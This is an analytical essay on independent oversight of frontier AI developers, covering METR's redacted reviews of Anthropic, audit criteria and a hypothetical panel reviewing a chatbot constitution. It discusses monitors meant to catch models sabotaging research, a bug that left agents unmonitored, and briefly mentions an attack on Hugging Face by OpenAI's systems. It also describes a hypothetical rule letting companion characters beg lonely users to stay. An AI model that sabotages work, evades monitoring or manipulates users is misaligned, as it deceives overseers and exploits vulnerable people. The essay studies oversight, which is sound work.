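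Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight would do most of the rest, such as checks on security and company governance. The public bodies might need hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction like the United States or the EU. The study shows how other industries divide the work but doesn't measure which arrangements catch the most problems, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat.

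Public evaluators have conflicts of interest of their own, even though they don't depend on a developer's fees. A government may want its country's companies to beat foreign competitors, or may be a large customer for the models it tests. Ministers can cut an evaluator's budget after an inconvenient report, much as a company can drop a private reviewer. A levy paid directly to the evaluator would protect it from budget cuts, and a fixed term for its director would make it harder for ministers to replace one who reported bad news.

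## What gets published and who can redact it

Even an independent reviewer can't warn the public if the company controls the report. Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, compared Synthroid, an expensive thyroid drug, with cheaper versions and found that they worked equally well. Synthroid's maker had paid for the study under a contract that barred publication without its written consent. The company objected to the findings, and Dong withdrew her paper in January 1995, shortly before a medical journal was due to print it. The paper came out more than two years later.

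### What there is to publish

A developer that promises to publish an outside review could mean several things. Suppose an evaluator checks whether a company would notice if one of its models sabotaged research. The company might announce only that the review took place. It might also publish the terms, such as what the evaluator could see and what the company could remove. It might publish the conclusion that the risk is low, with or without the evidence, such as the share of planted sabotage attempts its monitors caught. If the evaluator disagreed with the company on some points, the company might also publish that dissent and a reply saying what it accepts and what it will change.

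A customer with no technical knowledge can use the conclusion to decide whether to buy the product. An expert needs the evidence to check whether the conclusion follows. Anyone deciding how much to trust a favourable conclusion needs the terms of the review.

Announcing a review before the results are known helps outsiders detect suppressed reports, even if the announcement gives no details. Suppose 100 companies commission reviews, 20 of the reviews find a serious problem, and the companies suppress 10 of those reports. Outsiders see 90 reports, 10 of them bad, so serious problems look about half as common as they are. If all 100 companies had announced their reviews at the start, outsiders would notice that 10 reports never appeared and could ask why. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance partly for this reason.

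A reviewer's objections matter most when it agrees with the company's conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed in May, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It criticised the report's use of a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Someone who read only the two conclusions would have learned none of this. METR also published a second version of its review that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, but recommended reading the original.

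### Veto, delay and redaction

If a company can veto a whole report, the evaluator has a reason to soften it, even if the company never uses that power. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted any part of METR's October review of its report on misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues write that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for its restraint, because the review was unflattering. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review, and they might not have heard about one it blocked.

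A right to delay publication is easier to justify. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI company could reasonably ask for similar time to repair a safeguard. The contract needs to set a deadline, because without one the company could block publication indefinitely. Even a fixed delay can make the findings less useful when models change quickly. If a company replaces its models every four months, a 90-day delay leaves customers only about a month to use the findings.

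A contract can limit what the company may redact to fixed categories, such as instructions for making weapons or the design of an unreleased model. The evaluator can then object if a redacted paragraph fits none of them. If the contract instead lets the company remove anything that isn't already public, the company can cut nearly everything the evaluator learned from special access and choose which new findings to leave in.

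Some arrangements require approval in advance. METR ran a risk-reporting exercise with four companies in early 2026. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that it gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used. Under such a system, a company can withhold evidence just by not approving it, whereas redaction at least requires someone to pick out a passage and remove it.

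### The right to say that something is missing

Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitors miss three in ten sabotage attempts, and the company removes that sentence from the report. If the evaluator can't disclose the removal, the report looks complete. If the evaluator can mark where the sentence was, readers know something is missing but not whether it matters. If the evaluator can also say that the conclusion depended on the missing sentence, readers know they are taking the conclusion on trust.

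A reviewer's right to disclose redactions protects readers even when a company has good reasons for them, and it usually does the company little harm. A competitor can't copy a training method just from learning that a paragraph about training is missing. The right also discourages companies from redacting too much, because a long list of important gaps looks bad.

METR has often made such statements. After it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions and said that none had affected its conclusions. METR has also commented on Anthropic's redactions to its own risk reports, including in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how much these statements have varied.

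| Subject and date | Redacted text | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | METR's report | The redactions covered details of a checklist, extracts from the model's reasoning and context about an interim report, and did not affect the conclusions |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic's report | The redactions were small, and only those about computing power and differences between models mattered |
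| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Anthropic's report | Five redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions |
| Four companies' AI agents, early 2026 | METR's report | No redaction was important except where METR noted it |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment, October 2026 | METR's review | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | METR's report | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

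The statements can't reveal evidence that a company never put in its report. METR had no redactions to comment on in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which is about Anthropic's February report. Yet Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey, and METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have left it out. A company that wants to avoid visible redactions can summarise its evidence vaguely from the start. Evaluators should therefore also say which unpublished evidence their conclusions depend on.

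### How METR judges redactions

METR has used the same four criteria for Anthropic's redactions since the 2025 pilot:

1. Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
2. Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gave publicly.
3. Balance: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
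4. Materiality: whether the missing information bears on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

In the report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it made four redactions to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. It thought Anthropic should also have cited operational security as a reason for the public safety redaction, and could have published some information from one of the passages with little downside. METR judged that publishing all five passages would have hurt Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

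In its comments on the pilot, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed about differences between its models, because METR had relied on this information to judge their abilities. In response, Anthropic disclosed in the final version that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power it had used to train Claude Opus 4, though it kept the figure secret. Readers could then at least see what kind of evidence METR had.

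Readers can't see what the company removed, so they still have to trust the reviewer's comments on the redactions. But the four criteria make it harder for a company to give vague excuses, because if it cites security, it has to convince a reviewer who has read the redacted passage.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its most heavily redacted assessment, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help build better ones could improve them faster and faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the work at Anthropic took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*,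 adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests but was more open than METR expected. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, with clear goals and gradable results. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa reports that most but not all of the team reached this conclusion.

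The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score, but not METR's choices about which models to include and how to model the difficulty of the tests. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

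METR got a figure of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October, though it was very unsure. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still wait weeks for a training run, and all ten may fail.

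METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and described any other redactions that mattered, though it said some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the speed-up in AI R&D will continue.

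Readers therefore can't fully check how METR got from the public figures to its estimate. A sceptic could conclude from the public evidence that 1.4 was the best figure, and point out that a small speed-up might have ordinary causes. The redacted material might contain a good answer, but METR can't give it. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

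The assessment still added to public knowledge. Mowshowitz points out that people who saw only the released models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump without changing its overall rate of progress. METR's figures for newer internal models made that argument much weaker, and outsiders could work this out for themselves because METR had published the figures. People who saw only the AP (2026) summary, that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, missed the wide range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

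### Narrow redactions in October, broad ones in November

In October, three weeks before METR published this assessment, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff employee-like access. It said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In November, METR described a broader power, writing that Anthropic had been able to redact "any non-public information". Someone who had read only the October announcement would have expected METR to publish far more of its best evidence.

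METR began the work two months before the announcement, so an earlier agreement may have set the terms. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but redactions made for a single purpose can still remove most of the important evidence. The next assessment will be a better test of the October promise if METR states which terms apply.

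The November redactions do poorly on scope and materiality by METR's own criteria. Anthropic's reason was plausible, but it was general and covered many different pieces of evidence. Outsiders can't judge the balance between secrecy and transparency, because they don't know how useful each piece would be to a competitor.

### Two versions of the same risk report

On the same day, METR published a companion review of what Anthropic had said on this subject in its August risk report. The public version of the risk report said that AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported. METR had also read the private version.

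According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

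The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, or assumed that Anthropic was sure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, and also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

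Only someone who had read both versions could have found this discrepancy. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the companion review, but it let METR publish this criticism. That is some evidence that Anthropic didn't use its redactions mainly to avoid embarrassment, though it doesn't show what else they removed.

The correction also came late. METR published its review 113 days after 15 July. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice its old rate, it made more progress in that time than it used to make in seven months.

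### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Byrne gave Anthropic until 4 December to provide the full METR report or explain each redaction.

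Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. In a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the findings serious, but said the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other AI developers. White gave this reason for all the redactions and did not explain them individually.

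White conceded the main drawback: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The letter called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had made much the same admission and defence in November.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December. Byrne accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this did not rule out showing it privately to a parliamentary committee. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

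Byrne's reply shows that Anthropic's argument is incomplete. White explained why the company didn't want competitors to read the evidence, but they wouldn't read it if the committee kept it secret. Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse the new request, such as doubt that the committee could keep the evidence secret. In 2018 another Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. But that committee had not promised Facebook confidentiality, and it got the documents from a company that was suing Facebook, so the case is only a weak reason to distrust such a promise.

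Commons committees can formally demand documents, but the Commons has little practical power to punish a company that refuses. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Congress can enforce a subpoena in court, so Anthropic would find it harder to refuse.

### Why publish the evidence as well as the verdict?

Ajeya Cotra argued for much fuller publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before METR's assessment came out. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra argues that evaluators should work more like scientists, testing many hypotheses about the risk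 and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but could form their own views on the difficult judgements.

Cotra expects three benefits. First, companies could learn how others train and monitor their models in enough detail to copy what works. Competitors find it hard to share such details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they mostly learn from what others publish. Second, outside scientists could take part in setting safety standards. They would share the harm from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress than companies' employees would, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. Third, outsiders could evaluate the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, it is hard to tell a careless or overly friendly evaluator from a good one.

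Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and companies will redact intellectual property. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, for example, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as METR could, which isn't true of the November assessment.

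### Could publication make AI more dangerous?

Anthropic has a safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one. If AI is speeding up AI research dangerously, a detailed account of how Anthropic uses it could help competitors speed up too. A reader alarmed by METR's findings might therefore support some of the redactions. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction.

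The problem will probably recur, because evidence about why progress sped up can also help others speed it up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an earlier example from Anthropic, which interviewed the people involved and attributed the identifiable gains behind a jump in one model's abilities to human research. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support publicly, because the details were sensitive.

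Evidence about safety practices, which is mostly what Cotra is asking for, should need less secrecy than research methods. Learning that Anthropic's monitors missed three in ten sabotage attempts would do little to speed up a competitor, though knowing exactly which attempts they missed might help a criminal. A company that redacts this evidence as heavily as its research methods should have to give a separate reason.

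Companies can also publish a less precise version of a secret. METR was able to publish the speed-up as a ratio without describing the methods that produced it. Similarly, a company that doesn't want to reveal how much computing power it used for an experiment could say that the amount doubled in a year. This won't always work, because competitors can sometimes infer a method from a trend.

If companies had to publish everything, they might show evaluators much less. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. That seems right for this report, since a redacted assessment based on good evidence is better than a complete one based on public information. But it doesn't justify giving the company the final word on every redaction, because Anthropic might have agreed to somewhat less control, though nobody outside the negotiations knows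 how much less.

### Showing the full report to fewer people

A regulator could read material that the public can't. Drug companies give the US Food and Drug Administration valuable trade secrets about how they make their products, and the agency removes those secrets from the reviews it publishes. An AI regulator with the same access could check whether a redaction hid a danger and, if the law allowed it, act on what it found. Illinois, however, requires developers to send officials only the redacted copy of an audit.

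Another option is to show the evidence to a second reviewer who wasn't involved in the first assessment. Suppose a second team read everything METR had seen and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models only 1.2 times as fast as before. The team could publish that number without revealing any evidence, and readers would learn that METR's estimate depended heavily on judgement. If the second team also estimated about two times, readers could be more confident in METR's figure. The company shouldn't choose the second team, because it could pick one it expected to agree with METR.

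More readers mean more chances of a leak, and METR itself had two security near misses in 2026. Letting regulators and second reviewers read the evidence only in a secure reading room would reduce this risk. Anthropic has already trusted METR's staff with the evidence, so it would have to explain why a few more screened experts would be much more dangerous.

These private arrangements would provide only part of what Cotra wants. A second reviewer could expose a careless evaluator, but other companies couldn't copy good safety practices from a report they hadn't read, and most scientists still couldn't take part in the debate.

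An expiry date on redactions would help. Research secrets lose value as competitors make the same discoveries, so a contract could require the company to release redacted passages after a year unless it could show they were still dangerous. Old test scores would probably come out, while instructions for making a weapon would stay secret. People would see the evidence too late to influence the original decision, but they could find out whether the evaluator had judged that evidence well and whether the company had redacted more than necessary.

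Someone also has to settle disputes over redactions while a report is still current. A company with an open-ended right to redact would win every dispute, but an evaluator free to publish anything might reveal a real secret. An arbitrator whom both sides accept could read the disputed passage and decide within, say, two weeks. The company would have to persuade someone with no stake in its products that publishing the passage would be dangerous, and the evaluator could tell readers how many redactions the arbitrator had upheld.

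## Combining the tests and judging real arrangements

An evaluator could win every dispute over redactions and publish a complete report, and the company could still release the model anyway. Judging a whole arrangement therefore means deciding how far a strength on one test makes up for a weakness on another. Several groups have published criteria for external review, but they mostly leave this question open. They also differ on who should set the agenda and what should happen after a bad finding.

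### What the published criteria cover

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) proposes six requirements, called ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources, and expertise. Reviewers with a searching attitude look for problems nobody has thought of yet instead of working through a checklist. A fixed test missed Volkswagen's excess emissions because the company designed its cars to meet the standards only while regulators were testing them. Anderljung and colleagues suggest having several teams attack the same model and rewarding those that expose flaws.

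ASPIRE treats setting the agenda as part of independence. A developer has to give up some control over who the reviewers are, how they are paid, what they ask, what they see and who hears the results. These requirements cover scope, access, independence and much of publication, but not binding authority. ASPIRE says that the results "should inform decisions" about training, releasing or recalling a model. A company could therefore read a highly critical report, release the model on schedule and truthfully say that the report had informed its decision.

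In ASPIRE, Anderljung and colleagues also wanted at least six months of outside scrutiny before release, compared with the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control. Under its conditions, a developer must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would probably break the rule against other significant business. The letter also recommends that companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

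The letter sets a wide agenda that includes training, deployment, safeguards and any significant incidents of real-world harm. OpenAI's four current assessments cover much less. The conditions on independence, differing viewpoints and transparency protect what evaluators can conclude and say, but they don't oblige a company to act on the findings.

Hiring several evaluators helps less if they all have similar ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations belong to one network with common funders and overlapping staff. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman also argues that the Forum's AEF-1 standard can't stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of future access, an incentive that can remain even when an evaluator meets every rule about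 money.

SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people misuse biology, shows how much an evaluator can promise by itself. It chooses its own methods, writes its own public reports and discloses any funding from developers. It also keeps some test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them, and it can decline an evaluation. But no evaluator can promise that a developer will fix what it finds. That commitment has to come from the developer or the law, which helps explain why standards written by evaluators contain so little about authority.

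*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author Miles Brundage works at the nonprofit AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Each level describes how much confidence readers can place in an auditor's conclusion, favourable or not. An auditor could therefore be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible, and the company could still ignore the report.

Auditors have more control over the agenda at higher levels. At the first level, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and relies heavily on what the company says. At the third, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it, and someone other than the company pays. At the fourth and highest level, auditors use unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers to try to catch a company that is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a first-level audit would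 cost $300,000 to $600,000, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

The proposal gives auditors influence over developers through third parties. For example, governments could require audits before buying AI systems, and an audit's certificate could lapse when the system changed substantially. A developer might then fix a problem to keep a large customer, even though the auditor couldn't order it to.

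*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) addresses authority most directly. It recommends that a named senior employee be responsible for the company's response to each finding, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board. The company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and when, and why it refused any others. Eventually, evaluators could take the worst unresolved concerns to a government body, though this may be hard to arrange while the assessments are voluntary. These steps would bring warnings to people with the power to act on them, but wouldn't require them to act.

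Other documents mainly address disclosure or leave more to the company. *Audit Cards* (2025) provides a template for reporting how an auditor was selected and paid, what it could see, and when its results will become obsolete, but a company could honestly complete it for a very weak review. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as something for companies to use "where appropriate".

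A company can also shape the agenda just by choosing who does the review. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access and in what form, and people from the Global South are underrepresented as evaluators. An organisation that specialises in testing AI models for scheming will probably look for scheming, and it may do this very well without ever checking whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili.

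### Why one weak step can spoil a review

It's tempting to count how many criteria a review meets, but four passes and one failure can still add up to a useless review. Suppose a company has a serious problem. The chance that the problem is in scope is 0.9. If it is in scope, reviewers have a 0.8 chance of finding it. They report 0.9 of what they find, and the company acts on 0.1 of what they report. The chance that the review corrects the problem is:

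0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0648

The review therefore corrects the problem about 6.5 per cent of the time. Averaging the four numbers gives 0.675, which makes the review sound fairly good.

If reviewers became perfect at finding problems, the result would rise only to 8.1 per cent, while doubling the chance of action to 0.2 would raise it to 13 per cent. Even perfect scope, detection and reporting together would give only 10 per cent, because the company would still ignore nine in ten reports. Better tests are therefore of little use if nobody acts on the results, although they would help a lot where reviewers missed most problems but the company fixed every one they reported.

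The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real values for an AI developer. The calculation also treats the steps as a simple chain, which can be misleading.

A change to one step can affect another. Suppose the company acts on 10 per cent of findings that stay private but 40 per cent of those that become public. If reviewers can publish half of what they report, the company acts on 25 per cent overall, and the review corrects about 16 per cent of problems instead of 6.5 per cent. A right to publish can therefore partly make up for a lack of binding authority. Strengthening one step can also weaken another, as when a company that fears a veto gives reviewers less access.

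External review can also be useful by informing outsiders. In the original example, reviewers find and report about 65 of every 100 problems. If they publish half of these, outsiders learn about roughly 32 problems, even if the company fixes none. A review that fails on authority can therefore still be substantive, but one that also fails on publication has almost no way to make a difference.

Averages can also hide the most important failures. When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, it found a bug that left some AI agents unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is good evidence that the company acts on findings that are cheap to fix. But suppose the company fixes all 90 problems that are cheap to fix and none of the 10 that would each require cancelling a product. Its overall rate is 90 per cent, yet the review has failed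 on all the problems where the company most needed outside pressure. It makes more sense to calculate the rate separately for problems that are expensive to fix.

Finally, reviewers may get more than one chance to have a problem corrected. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. If each quarter brought an independent 6.5 per cent chance of correction, the chance over a year would be about 24 per cent. But if the company refused every time because the fix would cost too much, three more reports would barely help.

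### How four arrangements compare

The table rates four arrangements as they stood in early December 2026. "Strong" means that reviewers have most of what the test requires, and "weak" means that the company keeps most of the control. The Illinois audits don't start until 2028, so their ratings are based on the law alone.

| Test | Meta's Oversight Board | METR embedded at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Illinois audits |
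|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding authority | Partial: Meta follows rulings on posts but can refuse policy advice | Weak: Anthropic can ignore findings or end the arrangement | Weak: OpenAI can ignore the findings | Partial: no duty to fix problems, but breaking the framework can bring a fine |
| Scope | Partial: the Board picks its cases, but mostly about content | Partial: staff can follow leads, within Anthropic's agreement | Weak: four narrow projects, though METR has some freedom within its own | Partial: the law sets the subject, but the developer writes the framework |
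| Access | Partial: the Board relies on Meta to answer its questions | Strong: similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Partial: internal access, but only for each project | Strong: a legal right to materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Independence | Partial: a trust holds the money, but Meta helped choose the first members | Partial: no fees, but close social ties and a need for future access | Partial: OpenAI selected all four, and Goodfire mainly helps its researchers | Partial: the auditor must be independent, but the developer hires it |
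| Publication | Strong: the Board publishes its rulings, and Meta answers its advice publicly | Partial: no veto over reports, but broad redactions in November | Partial: assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for redactions | Partial: the company must publish a redacted copy |

Others could reasonably disagree with some of these ratings. Bak-Coleman might rate METR as weak on independence because it needs future access. METR's excellent access would then be worth less, since readers couldn't be sure that it reported the worst of what it saw.

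None of the reviewers in the table can stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing frontier AI. OpenAI's arrangement doesn't yet address this concern.

Nobody designed METR's reviews and the Illinois law as a pair, but together they could make more difference than either would alone. METR can find problems inside Anthropic that the state will rarely see, but it can't punish the company as the state can. If METR published evidence that Anthropic had broken its own safety framework, the state's Attorney General could use it in court once the law's main duties applied. An Illinois auditor might also ask to see METR's unredacted reports.

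Anthropic could improve its weakest rating without a new law by promising in its safety framework to delay a release if METR reported a specified problem. It would need to let METR decide whether the problem had occurred. Otherwise, Anthropic could avoid the delay by disagreeing with METR.

### A panel to review a model constitution

Suppose a company has written a constitution for its chatbot and invites a panel of twelve people to review it. Adults can pay extra to talk to companion characters, and one rule in the constitution lets these characters beg users not to log off. The rule keeps lonely customers talking and earns the company a lot of money. The company could write the panel's contract in two very different ways.

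In the symbolic version, the panel comments on five sections that the company chose, none of which contains the companion rule. In the substantive version, the panel can examine any part of the constitution and the internal guidance that staff use to interpret it. It can also conclude that the company shouldn't settle a particular question alone.

Under the symbolic contract, the chief executive chooses twelve well-known people, pays them each year and decides whom to invite back. Under the substantive contract, an outside body chooses six experts and selects six members of the public by lottery. The experts can explain what is known about loneliness, and the members of the public make it harder to treat a question of values as a technical one. All twelve serve a single three-year term, and their pay comes from a trust the company can't revoke.

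Members with the symbolic contract receive the published constitution and a slide presentation. Those with the substantive one can also read earlier drafts and user complaints, interview staff, and see how well the model follows each rule. Their research budget means they could ask an evaluator to measure how much longer people talk when a companion begs them to stay. The result wouldn't prove that the rule was wrong, but it would show how much the rule could affect users.

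Timing matters too, because the company can change the rule more easily early on. The substantive panel starts work three months before training, whereas the symbolic panel meets two weeks before launch, after the company has trained the model and advertised the companions.

In the symbolic contract, the company promises to consider the panel's advice carefully. In the substantive one, it must answer every recommendation publicly within 30 days and explain any refusal. On a short list of subjects, including children and emotional dependence, the company can't use a rule if at least eight panel members object. The trust that pays the panel can sue the company for breaking this clause, so enforcement doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

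The symbolic panel gives its report to the company under a confidentiality clause, and the company announces that independent experts have reviewed its constitution. The substantive panel publishes its own report, including any disagreements between members. The company can ask an outside arbitrator to remove trade secrets or private information, but can't remove criticism. If the company mentions the review in advertising, it must link to the full report.

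The company can dissolve the symbolic panel at any time by email. The substantive panel has a three-year contract and can publish a final report even if the company refuses to renew that contract.

Suppose ten members think the companion rule exploits lonely people. The symbolic panel can't formally discuss this objection, and the company gets good publicity from a review that left out the most serious one. Under the substantive contract, the company has to drop the rule. If only seven members objected, it could keep the rule but would have to explain why publicly.

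The substantive contract has drawbacks. Members might block a harmless rule that many adults like, and a company might respond by writing a vague constitution and putting its real instructions elsewhere. The panel's access to internal guidance and test results would help it notice this, though perhaps not always. Three months may be too long to wait for an urgent safety fix, so the contract could let the company make temporary changes that expire unless the panel reviews them.

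A company unwilling to accept a veto could still agree to the other clauses. A right to publish and a duty to reply would restrict it much less, and they might have a large effect if the company worried about its reputation. The companion rule would be a good test, because the company would lose money by accepting the panel's advice.

### Could a good review still legitimate private power?

The panel with the better contract passes all five tests. But the company still wrote the constitution, decided to invite a panel and agreed which subjects the panel could veto. Millions of people will use a chatbot whose values a private company mostly chose, and the panel's approval may make them less likely to ask why the company had the right to choose those values.

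Van Geuns (2025), in *Beyond the Façade*, similarly complains that companies collect criticism through AI audits and public participation, turn it into unthreatening reports, and present those reports as evidence that something is being done. Van Geuns describes technology companies as "private legislators" that design the ethical frameworks governing their own conduct. Better review could make this problem worse, because people may soon see through a sham panel, while a respected one that sometimes overrules the company could make the company's role in setting the rules seem fair.

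The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but was often vague about what they had to do. Many set up equal opportunity offices, antidiscrimination policies and complaint procedures. Some of these worked, but others were mainly symbolic. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges increasingly treated the presence of such structures as evidence of compliance, without properly checking whether they worked. Employers had therefore helped define what counted as compliance.

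Something similar could happen with AI, where state laws already hold large developers to safety frameworks they write themselves. A future court might accept a constitution panel as proof that a company had taken enough care over its model's values.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti describes ethics washing, in which technology companies use the language of ethics, and bodies such as ethics boards, to support self-regulation and look responsible. She also criticises "ethics bashing", in which people dismiss moral philosophy itself because companies misuse it. Both ideas apply to the panel. Its members might make excellent arguments about loneliness and manipulation, which could be useful to legislators even if the company invited the members for publicity. But good arguments about what a rule should be don't show that the company is entitled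 to make it.

Defenders of review can reply that some constraint is better than none. The company will choose its chatbot's values next year whether or not anyone reviews them. If the panel blocks the companion rule, it protects lonely users now, while refusing to take part wouldn't give the decision to a parliament. Public control also has dangers, since a government that wrote every chatbot's values might tell the chatbots to defend it.

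This reply is convincing if review doesn't delay better rules. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 serious problems arise each year, voluntary review corrects 13 of them, and a good law would correct 50. Without any review, the law takes effect after two years and corrects 150 problems by the end of the fifth year. If companies use review for those first two years and the law still arrives on time, the total rises to 176. If review makes legislators feel less urgency and the law arrives a year late, the total is 139. That is lower than with no review at all, because three years of review correct 39 problems, while the law would have corrected 50 in the year it was delayed.

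The other main reply is that review can produce evidence for public rules. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported stronger powers for EU regulators and cited evaluators' published experience of what tests through an ordinary interface can miss. A draft of the rules would let the regulators examine model weights and hosting infrastructure, with every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. The chief executive of Apollo Research has also testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI.

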